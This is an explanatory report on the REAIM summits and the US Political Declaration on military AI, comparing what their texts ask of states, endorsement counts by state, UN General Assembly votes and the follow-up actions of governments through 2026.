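# The REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI: what they achieved

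## The summits, the US declaration and what their texts ask of states

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) not only in weapons but also to sort intelligence, suggest targets to commanders, plan supplies and help run payrolls. Since 2023 governments have made two sets of political commitments on how militaries should develop and use AI. One set comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. The other is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and opened to other states. Governments make these commitments by publicly endorsing a text, which creates no legal duty.

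### Why the two processes began

Before 2023, talks between governments on military AI had dealt only with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The main forum was a UN group of governmental experts, which the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up in 2016. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, the group works by consensus and had failed to agree even on what an autonomous weapon is. A clear majority of its members wanted a binding treaty, but the United States did not.

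The Dutch government planned its summit to cover what the group left out. In its call for proposals, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and gave REAIM the broader topic of military applications of AI. The summit was also open to people who have little or no voice in arms control talks, and some 2,000 delegates from ministries, companies, universities and civil society came to The Hague. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) presented the outcome as a way to move the responsible use of AI up the political agenda.

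The US State Department (2023) gave a similar reason in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense. It pointed out that the UN group dealt only with weapons, and described the Declaration as an extension of existing Pentagon policy to military AI in general. It also repeated that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the Declaration suited a government that wanted shared norms without new law.

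The main dates are these:

- 15–16 February 2023: the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, ended with a Call to Action. On the second day the United States unveiled the first version of its Political Declaration, which no other state had yet endorsed.
- November 2023: the United States published a revised Declaration, this time with a first group of endorsing states.
- 19–20 March 2024: the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting of those states, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).
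- 9–10 September 2024: the second summit, in Seoul, produced the Blueprint for Action.
- December 2024: the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had led. A second resolution, 80/58, followed in 2025.
- Early 2025: the new US administration paused all work to advance the Declaration, as Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, recounts.
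- 4–5 February 2026: the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced the Pathways to Action.
- 15–17 June 2026: states held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, under resolution 80/58.
- 7–8 April 2027: Kenya is due to host the fourth summit in Nairobi.

### What "non-binding" means

The US Political Declaration and the three summit documents are not legally binding. States do not sign and ratify them as they normally would a treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and failing to follow them is not in itself a breach of international law. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that the Declaration neither alters a state's legal obligations nor adds to them. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop it. None of the four texts provides for inspectors, compulsory reports or penalties, and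 the United States needed no withdrawal procedure when it stopped promoting its own Declaration.

International humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, still binds a state that uses AI in an attack, whether or not the state has endorsed the summit texts or the US declaration.

The nearest thing to a reporting duty is the Declaration's pledge to "release appropriate information" about implementation. Each government decides what is appropriate. The pledge sets no deadline and names no body to receive the information, so a short statement on a ministry's website might well satisfy it.

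### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The November 2023 version of the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures that states "should" take, then six pledges that the endorsing states "will" carry out. The first pledge is to implement the ten measures, so this firmer commitment depends on their softer wording. Seven of the measures begin with "should ensure". Elsewhere, states should "take appropriate steps" or, weaker still, "consider".

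Three of the measures concern law and command. Military organisations should adopt and implement principles for responsible AI. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure or misuse would have grave consequences. Steene and Jenks give the example of the Pentagon's rule that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. States should also take steps, "such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI within their existing obligations. In a legal review, lawyers check whether forces could use a system lawfully. Such reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks think training in the law of war could also count as an appropriate step.

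Under two more measures, the people who handle the systems should exercise appropriate care, and those who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits. The training should also protect against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

The remaining five are closer to engineering:

- States should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.
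- A state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. Outsiders gain no such access.
- Every system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its designers should build it for those.
- Testing should be rigorous and cover the whole life of the system. Where a system goes on learning after deployment, the state should check that critical safety features have not degraded.
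- Safeguards should limit the harm from failures, for example through the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the declaration's ten measures. Steene and Jenks treat the word as a sliding scale, on which graver consequences call for stricter tests and stronger safeguards. Such a scale is hard to avoid in a text that covers both accounting software and missiles, but it also leaves each state to decide how strict its own tests and safeguards should be.

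The first version, from February 2023, had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* prints in full. The later list of ten omits two of them. One was the clause on nuclear weapons, discussed below. The other, a commitment to continue discussions, moved into the six pledges in the November text, though Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrote that the revision had abandoned it.

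Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged the other edits to be improvements or very minor. Some were improvements, such as the new warning about automation bias and the new requirement that development methods be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. Three deletions are harder to reconcile with his judgement. In February states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" their principles, but the November version omits "publish". It also omits a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the measure on care, and a request that states discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI.

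### What the summit documents add and drop

The Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague, is the least demanding of the four texts. The first 16 of its 25 points are mostly acknowledgements, including one that the participants "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do to military affairs. The last nine contain the actual requests, typically worded with the verb "invite". States should develop national strategies and principles, share lessons and build up knowledge. The wording on responsibility is firmer, as the participants "will work to ensure" that humans remain accountable for decisions. Unlike the US Declaration, the Call covers how militaries collect, share and delete data, and it addresses companies and researchers as well as governments. It does not call for legal reviews or senior oversight, or require that a system have defined uses.

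Lee reported for Reuters on the day, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, that the Seoul document offered more practical guidance. The Blueprint for Action, or REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points. It names the applications that deserve most attention, among them AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and decision-support systems for combat, which analyse data and recommend actions to commanders. It states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that human involvement should include measures on judgement and control over the use of force. It is also the first of the summit texts to include legal reviews, though states only "encourage" the development of procedures for them. On testing, oversight and training, states only "commit to engaging in further discussions". Another point says that work on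 responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

Spain wanted its summit to turn agreed principles into what *Summit 2026*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls "effective and tangible measures". The Pathways to Action of REAIM (2026) do give more practical detail. The last 21 of the document's 28 numbered paragraphs are recommendations, nine of them for action within each state. States should "conduct" legal reviews, in line with their existing obligations. Militaries should keep audit trails, with a mechanism for reporting incidents, and write testing requirements into procurement. Operators should have a period of structured training before a system enters service. The document also encourages governments to name a responsible official, perhaps a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". For cooperation between states, the Pathways suggest voluntary exchanges of policies and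 review methods, visits to facilities, and crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of escalation.

Some duties are light even in the Pathways, the most practical of the summit texts. States need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment, and they share information "where consistent with national security". The Pathways drop the Seoul Blueprint's phrase about human control over the use of force. They state instead that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, with a degree of human involvement that depends on context. They also don't mention the US Political Declaration, which the Blueprint listed among related initiatives. None of the three summit documents includes one of the Declaration's more concrete ideas, the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

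### One clause through every text: human control over nuclear weapons

The clause is older than both processes. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, trace it to a July 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise plausibly covers the early-warning analysis that a leader sees before deciding, as well as the launch order, although no text specifies how much control is enough.

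The United States put the same wording into the February 2023 version of its Declaration, as the second of twelve practices. The Call to Action from that month's summit has no nuclear clause. By November the clause was gone from the Declaration. Su and colleagues report that US officials said consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". According to Depp, many of the signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons.

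Point 5 of the Seoul Blueprint restores the nuclear clause. It repeats the 2022 wording and adds that it is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition seems to answer the objection that Depp describes. Fortune (2024) opened its report on the summit with the nuclear commitment. The Pathways to Action, issued seventeen months later, again omits the clause without explanation and does not contain the word "nuclear".

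| Text | Nuclear clause |
|---|---|
| Political Declaration, first version (February 2023) | Yes, second of twelve practices |
| Call to Action (February 2023) | No |
| Political Declaration, revised version (November 2023) | No |
| Blueprint for Action (September 2024) | Yes, in point 5 |
| Pathways to Action (February 2026) | No |

The Pathways address the subject indirectly. The endorsing states "take note" of a report by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up after the first summit, and of its recommendations. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a recommendation does not mean accepting it. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, one of the recommendations was that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

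A missing clause does not necessarily mean a change of policy. France and the United Kingdom endorsed the Pathways, but both had separately made the nuclear promise in 2022. Endorsing a text that includes the clause also does not prove that a state changed its practice. In March 2024 Depp counted Pakistan among the nuclear-armed states that had made no statement on human control of their weapons. Six months later Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, including the clause. This was a new public commitment, but the Blueprint does not show whether Pakistan's armed forces run their nuclear command any differently because of it.

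## Which states endorsed, which stayed out, and what the counts show

No treaty office keeps a register of endorsements, so the totals come from the host governments and the US State Department or, failing those, from researchers and reporters. Each total needs a date because states join late. The count for A Coruña, for example, rose by ten after the summit closed.

| | Call to Action | Political Declaration | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
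|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 February 2023 | 13 November 2023 (revised version) | 10 September 2024 | 5 February 2026 |
| States attending | About 80 | No summit | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsements on the day | "More than 60" | 46 | 61 | 35 |
| Latest count | 57 | 58 | 63 | 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed; stopped promoting it in 2025 | Endorsed | Declined |
| China | Endorsed | Not among the 46 | Attended, declined | Declined |
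| Russia | Not invited | Not among the 46 | Not invited | Not invited |
| India | Unconfirmed | Not among the 46 | Attended, declined | Not on the list |
| Israel | Unconfirmed | Not among the 46 | Attended, declined | Not on the list |
| Ukraine | Unconfirmed | Not among the 46 | Took part; endorsement unconfirmed | Endorsed |

Some positions remain unconfirmed because neither the text of the Call to Action nor South Korea's announcement of the Blueprint names the endorsing states.

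### The Hague and Seoul

Published counts of states endorsing the Call to Action range from "more than 50" to "more than 60". The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), gave the higher figure in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*. The legal news service Courthouse News reported 60 and said twenty other states had attended without signing, for reasons not yet clear. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

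The most precise figure is 57, which is consistent with the "more than 50" in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, and with the "around 60" in many news reports. Only the minister's figure is higher. He may have rounded up or counted delegations that had promised support but not yet confirmed it.

The figures for Seoul agree more closely. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61 endorsing states, out of more than 90 at the ministers' meeting. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 63, so two more states probably joined after the summit closed.

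### The Political Declaration: from 1 to 58

No other state had endorsed the US Declaration when the United States unveiled it in February 2023. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of supporters. The legal affairs site Lawfare counts 31 states in this group, while Steene and Jenks count 32, probably because they include the United States. On 13 November, the US State Department named 45 governments that had joined the United States. That makes 46 endorsers, though headlines used the figure of 45, which excludes the United States.

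Growth then slowed. Lawfare later gave a total of 49, and Akin Gump reported 54 at the first plenary meeting in March 2024. Sixty countries sent people to that meeting, so at least six attended without having endorsed. The last published total is 58, which Palayer and Bruun give for the end of December 2024, a few weeks before a new US administration took office and paused the work.

According to Palayer and Bruun, the United States dropped the nuclear clause and made other revisions to attract more support. The jump from 1 endorser to 46 suggests that the revisions worked, though a diplomatic campaign over the same months could have produced the same increase. The total of 58 is harder to interpret now because it records who supported the text while the United States was promoting it, and no government has since had to say whether it still does.

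### How one summit produced both "a third" and "over half"

The A Coruña summit closed on 5 February 2026 with 35 endorsements of the Pathways from 85 attending states, according to Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). That is 41%, although the report called it "around a third". RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, equal to 47% of the number attending. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45 names, or 53%. The reported share therefore ranges from a third to over half, depending on the source and its date.

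The later percentages are also slightly unreliable because a state can endorse the Pathways without having attended the summit in Spain. Any state that did so would be counted among the 45 endorsers but not the 85 attendees.

Closing-day counts allow a fair comparison of the summits. About 60 of 80 attending states endorsed in The Hague (75%), 61 of 96 in Seoul (64%) and 35 of 85 in A Coruña (41%). The share had already fallen in Seoul, but higher attendance kept the total level. The steep fall came in A Coruña in 2026, when 26 fewer states endorsed than in Seoul. On the latest counts, 63 for Seoul and 45 for A Coruña, the drop is 18, or 29%, which is serious but much smaller than the first reports implied. Attendance fell much less, from 96 states to 85.

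### Who dropped out and who joined

Sixty-three governments endorsed the Seoul Blueprint and 45 have endorsed the A Coruña Pathways, so at least 18 that supported the first text have not endorsed the second. The number is higher if any of the 45 did not endorse the Blueprint. The United States is certainly among them, but South Korea's announcement gave only a total for Seoul, without names, so it does not identify the others. Pakistan and Canada endorsed both texts.

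The State Department's list of November 2023 names the 46 states that had endorsed the Declaration by then, so it can be compared with the Spanish list for the Pathways. Thirty-four states appear on both. The twelve only on the American list are the United States, Estonia, Kosovo, Latvia, Liberia, Libya, Lithuania, Malawi, Montenegro, North Macedonia, San Marino and Slovakia. Eleven are only on the Spanish list: Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Kenya, Norway, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal, Switzerland and Ukraine. Some of these eleven may have joined the Declaration in 2024, when its total rose from 46 to 58.

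The two lists differ more in which states they include than in length. Eight of the eleven newcomers are from Africa, Asia or Latin America, including Kenya, the host of the next summit. Still, 31 of the 45 governments that endorsed the Pathways are European, if Türkiye, Cyprus and the South Caucasus count as Europe. Only four are African and three Latin American.

Ukraine's endorsement stands out because the country is at war and its forces use AI in the fighting. The endorsement is evidence that a government under military pressure can support such a text, though it may equally be evidence that the text requires little.

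### Three ways of being absent

Russia is missing from the summit lists because the organisers did not invite it. Palayer and Bruun attribute its exclusion from Seoul to its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) gives the same reason for its exclusion from the whole series. Its absence therefore doesn't show whether it would have endorsed, though its later statements leave little doubt that it would have refused. At UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others.

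A refusal by a government that sent a delegation is more informative than an absence. China, India and Israel all went to Seoul and declined to endorse the Blueprint. They were among 30 attending states that did not endorse it, by the count in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). In A Coruña, 50 of the 85 attending states had not endorsed the text when the summit closed. Not all of these cases amount to rejection, because a delegation may lack clearance from its capital on the day. The ten late endorsements suggest that several did.

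Most of the states missing from the lists never took part in the summits. About a hundred of the UN's 193 members were absent from each one. A small state with no military AI programme and few diplomats may have no view on the Pathways, so it would be a mistake to count it as an opponent.

### The reasons governments gave

Reuters reported that the United States and China "opted out" in A Coruña. Neither gave a reason, so their motives can only be inferred from their conduct elsewhere.

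In 2025 the United States voted against the Dutch and South Korean UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation warned that the text started down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Just Security reports that the United States also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. A few days before the vote, the United States had said in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that military AI was beneficial because better-informed commanders would cause less unintended harm.

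These arguments do not fully apply to A Coruña, because REAIM is not a UN body and, as Just Security notes, Washington has not rejected it in the way it has rejected a UN role. But within about eighteen months, the United States paused its own Declaration, voted against the resolution, declined the Pathways and stayed away from the June 2026 talks in Geneva. These decisions most likely reflect a general change of policy under the new administration rather than an objection to any particular paragraph.

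China, by contrast, endorsed in The Hague and declined in Seoul with no change of government in between. At the Seoul ministers' meeting, it pointed to its own Global Initiative for AI Governance, launched in October 2023. The Asia Pacific Foundation infers that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. The foundation also reports that observers suspect China does not want limits while it competes with the United States to bring AI into its armed forces.

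China's later conduct fits the first reading well. It voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the Geneva talks and supported a new UN process. This also fits the second reading, because UN talks have so far put no limits on anyone. The Blueprint's nuclear clause cannot fully explain China's refusals, because China also declined the Pathways, which have no such clause.

Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of those relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. None of the delegates named a country that held back for this reason.

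The Spanish list gives the claim some support. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, so most allies were willing to endorse without the United States. The eight missing are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Most of the seven European members missing from the list lie on or near the alliance's eastern edge, where governments depend heavily on American protection, and six of the seven had endorsed the US Declaration in 2023. One would expect this if some allies did not want to be seen choosing sides. This does not prove the claim, because Finland and Romania are just as exposed and did endorse, and some of the seven may not have sent anyone to Spain.

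The delegates' second explanation was the text itself. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. On this account, making the document more practical lost it some support. The two explanations are compatible, and their effects cannot be separated using the counts alone, because the text became more specific and the United States withdrew its support between the same two summits.

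### The votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also brought resolutions on military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state can vote and the record lists which states voted against or abstained. Drafts go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The full Assembly voted as follows on the first two resolutions, according to Palayer and Bruun for 2024 and the United Nations for 2025.

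| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (December 2024) | 159 | 2: North Korea, Russia | 5: Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| 80/58 (December 2025) | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

Palayer and Bruun attribute the 2024 tally to the First Committee but date it 24 December, when the full Assembly adopted the resolution. The committee had approved the draft on 6 November.

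Russia objected in 2024 that the resolution would fragment existing talks and used unclear terms. It also objected that the resolution reflected the views of a group that was not inclusive, and the group had in fact deliberately left Russia out.

A third resolution passed the First Committee on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), published on the South Korean government's news site. The rise from 167 to 171 does not show that support grew, because the earlier count is from the full Assembly and the later one is from the committee, and attendance varies between the two. For example, the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will records that a 2025 resolution on conventional arms control had 171 votes in the committee and 179 in the Assembly. It is safer to conclude that support has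 stayed level and very high, even after the United States changed sides.

These votes count strongly against the claim that support for governing military AI collapsed. No state on the Spanish list voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained. At least 122 of the governments that voted for it have not endorsed the Pathways, and at least 82 were not in A Coruña. Opposition to discussing the subject does not explain their absence from the list.

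But voting for discussion commits a government to less than an endorsement does. The operative part of resolution 80/58 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva at which states could share their views, and a government could vote for it without accepting any description of how its own forces should behave. The Pathways do describe such behaviour, so a journalist or an opposition politician can later ask a defence ministry whether it keeps the recommended audit trails. A ministry is therefore likely to want to read the text closely before agreeing to it. A diplomat who votes yes at the UN also joins a large majority and attracts no attention, whereas endorsing a REAIM document is a separate step that a government can avoid by doing nothing.

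China voted for the 2025 resolution but declined to endorse the last two summit texts, which makes it the clearest example of the gap between support for the two. The United States is the exception because it did not support even a resolution about holding talks. Its vote is therefore a stronger signal of its position than its absence from the A Coruña list.

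## What governments did after endorsing

Endorsing a text or voting for a resolution is quick, so governments' actions over the following months are better evidence of how seriously they took the commitments. However, most of the public record concerns meetings and reports, with very little about armed forces.

### The Political Declaration's only plenary

When the revised Declaration came out, Steene and Jenks wrote that the United States would convene "a regular dialogue among endorsing states" from early 2024. The first meeting took place on time, at the University of Maryland on 19–20 March 2024. CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted it, gives these dates in *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), though Harjani dates the meeting to November.

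According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the 54 endorsing governments took part in the first meeting about carrying out the declaration, along with 14 observers. The other eight missed it, even though some participants joined online.

Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Its officials demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public set of guides and software for checking a system against ethical principles. CISSM records that states including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were developing policies to implement the Declaration. Participants repeatedly raised the problem of biased data, which could lead a system to mistake civilians for fighters.

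The meeting also set up three working groups, which divided nine of the ten measures between them:

| Working group | Led by | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, rigorous testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight, unintended bias |

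The measure without a group was the first step for any newcomer, that a military should adopt principles for responsible AI.

US officials had large ambitions for this process. Madeline Mortelmans of the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and was about what states actually do. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official, called the Maryland meeting the "first annual plenary" and said it had set out a work plan. The groups were to gather ideas for a second conference in 2025. Dean had just led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam, partly to discuss military AI.

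That conference never happened. Harjani writes that the Biden administration held only one plenary before the new administration paused the work, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that the process stopped. Neither account names anything the working groups produced. The groups had about ten months, and because the talks between governments were closed, they may have exchanged drafts or test methods that nobody published. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal could in principle have kept their groups going without the United States, but neither account mentions any attempt. In July 2026 both Harjani and Just Security still described the US effort as paused or suspended.

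The endorsing states made six pledges in the November 2023 text, including one to continue their discussions. The United States wrote that pledge and hosted the only plenary, but then stopped convening the group. Of the publicly known acts by endorsing states, this is the hardest to reconcile with the Declaration's wording.

### The Global Commission's advice and what states took from it

REAIM has lasted longer, partly because several governments share the work. Before the second and third summits, the organisers held regional consultations, and Kenya convened the African rounds in 2024 and 2025. According to Harjani, participants in the 2025 meetings wanted more help building expertise at the regional level.

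The Dutch government also created the Global Commission. Its chair, the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners come from fields such as computer science, law and military strategy. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates the Commission's report, which followed 18 months of work, to 24 September 2025. The report represents the views of the chair and commissioners and does not commit any government.

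The report itself, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), starts from three guiding principles:

- Military AI must comply with international law, and widely shared ethical principles should guide its use.
- Developers must follow a structured process of design and testing over the whole life of a system, so that humans keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions.
- Institutions must give the people involved the training and the tools to make informed decisions.

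The Commission calls the general approach "responsibility by design." It means that engineers and lawyers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, when it is still fairly easy to change, rather than leave this to a review of the finished product.

RSIS compared the five core recommendations with the Pathways to Action, which states adopted less than five months later, and found that the Pathways included two of them.

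| Global Commission's recommendation | In the Pathways? |
|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes, paragraphs 8–10 |
| Agree, at a legally binding level, that humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, backed by training and testing | Yes, paragraphs 12, 15 and 19–21 |
| Set up a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | No |
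| Set up a central network of experts to spread knowledge | No |

This count slightly understates what the Pathways offers. Paragraph 24 recommends regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the functions of an expert network, though without a central hub. Paragraph 28 addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts", so the drafters expected more summits even though they created no permanent body. The headline of the Commission's nuclear recommendation asks for a legally binding agreement, but the explanation below it would also allow national policy declarations instead.

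States accepted the two recommendations that each government can carry out at home and at its own pace, but not the three that would have required a shared institution or a legal commitment. RSIS gives a similar explanation for the omissions, saying that states are wary of paying for new multilateral bodies and that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. It cites a 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on.

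The nuclear part of that explanation is incomplete. Only three of the 45 states on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list have nuclear weapons: France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. All three had already accepted human control in some non-binding form. Their resistance could explain why there is no binding commitment, but hardly why there is no nuclear clause at all. Perhaps the drafters still hoped to win over the United States or China.

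Governments also knew about the other proposals that were left out. Ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom sent the Commission comments during 2025, and all six governments later endorsed the Pathways.

The Commission's influence is harder to judge. Respect for international law and human accountability were in the summit texts before it reported, so their presence in the Pathways is weak evidence that it had an effect. Paragraph 9 is clearer evidence, because it calls for states to develop a "responsible by design" approach, which is nearly the Commission's own phrase.

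### From the summits to the United Nations

At the UN, the first Dutch and South Korean resolution requested that the Secretary-General collect governments' views. He summarised them in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The second resolution provided for only three days of informal exchanges, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026.

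Just Security reports that most states present wanted a new UN process open to every member, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. Several added that the group would need a narrow agenda to be effective, such as ways to build trust between states or the responsible design of systems. China backed a new process and criticised the United States, which was absent, for weak oversight of its AI companies.

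Russia said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block an outcome. US opposition to discussing emerging technologies had kept the commission from meeting formally earlier in the year, so the proposal was unlikely to lead to a dialogue soon.

Timing was another obstacle. Many states wanted to know the future of the separate group on autonomous weapons before committing to another process, but a conference was to decide that in mid-November, after the First Committee's votes in October. The resolution the committee approved on 30 October 2026 provides for a "structured dialogue". Judging by its name, this is less formal than the working group many states had asked for, but it keeps the subject on the UN's agenda.

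On 17 June the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva, launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, said it had received funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The centre planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October and was drafting voluntary guidelines for companies. Funding from all five powers is notable because they cannot agree on a text, but paying for research does not commit a government to anything about its own forces.

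Kenya announced at the June meetings that the fourth REAIM summit would take place in Nairobi in April 2027. Some observers had expected the summit in Spain to be the last, so the announcement was the firmest sign that the series would continue. The Nairobi summit will be the first in Africa, though Kenya has already co-hosted the one in Seoul. As of July 2026, Harjani still considered it an open question whether Nairobi would produce another document for states to endorse.

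### Policy and practice in three endorsing states

None of this shows what armed forces do. The best available evidence of that is national policy, but a policy counts as an effect of these texts only if it came after them and would not have been adopted without them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands are good states to check because all three supported both processes early. If the texts changed little there, one should not assume they changed much elsewhere.

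The United States had most of the relevant rules in place before the Declaration, so it was mostly asking other states to do what its own policy already required. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI during Donald Trump's first term. It revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before the State Department unveiled the Declaration. The Pentagon released its Responsible AI Toolkit later, in November 2023, but had been planning it since a June 2022 strategy.

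The Pentagon kept updating its rules in 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks listed new guidelines, revised directives and the Declaration among the achievements of the Pentagon's AI office, but she did not present the Declaration as the reason for the others. Any effect the Declaration had in this period was probably abroad. Hicks said that allies now used the Pentagon's tools, and US officials could show those tools to 60 countries at the Maryland meeting. Even so, allies had reasons to endorse that had little to do with changing their own rules. An Australian defence official told DefenseScoop that signing was part of "building trust with our partners and allies".

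US policy then changed. The defence AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security, and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The only limit it sets on military use of AI is that the use be lawful. A month later, the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than they had sent to Seoul, according to *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

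The Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

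Neither the strategy nor the dispute by itself breaches the Declaration, which permits autonomous weapons, has no measure on domestic surveillance and does not oblige a government to accept a supplier's conditions. A rule permitting any lawful use is also compatible with the Declaration's measure on legal obligations. However, the Declaration calls for more than legality, including rigorous testing, trained users and steps against bias. The Pentagon would depart from the text if it fielded systems without these. Its strategy hardly mentions responsibility, which makes such a departure easier to imagine but does not show that one has happened.

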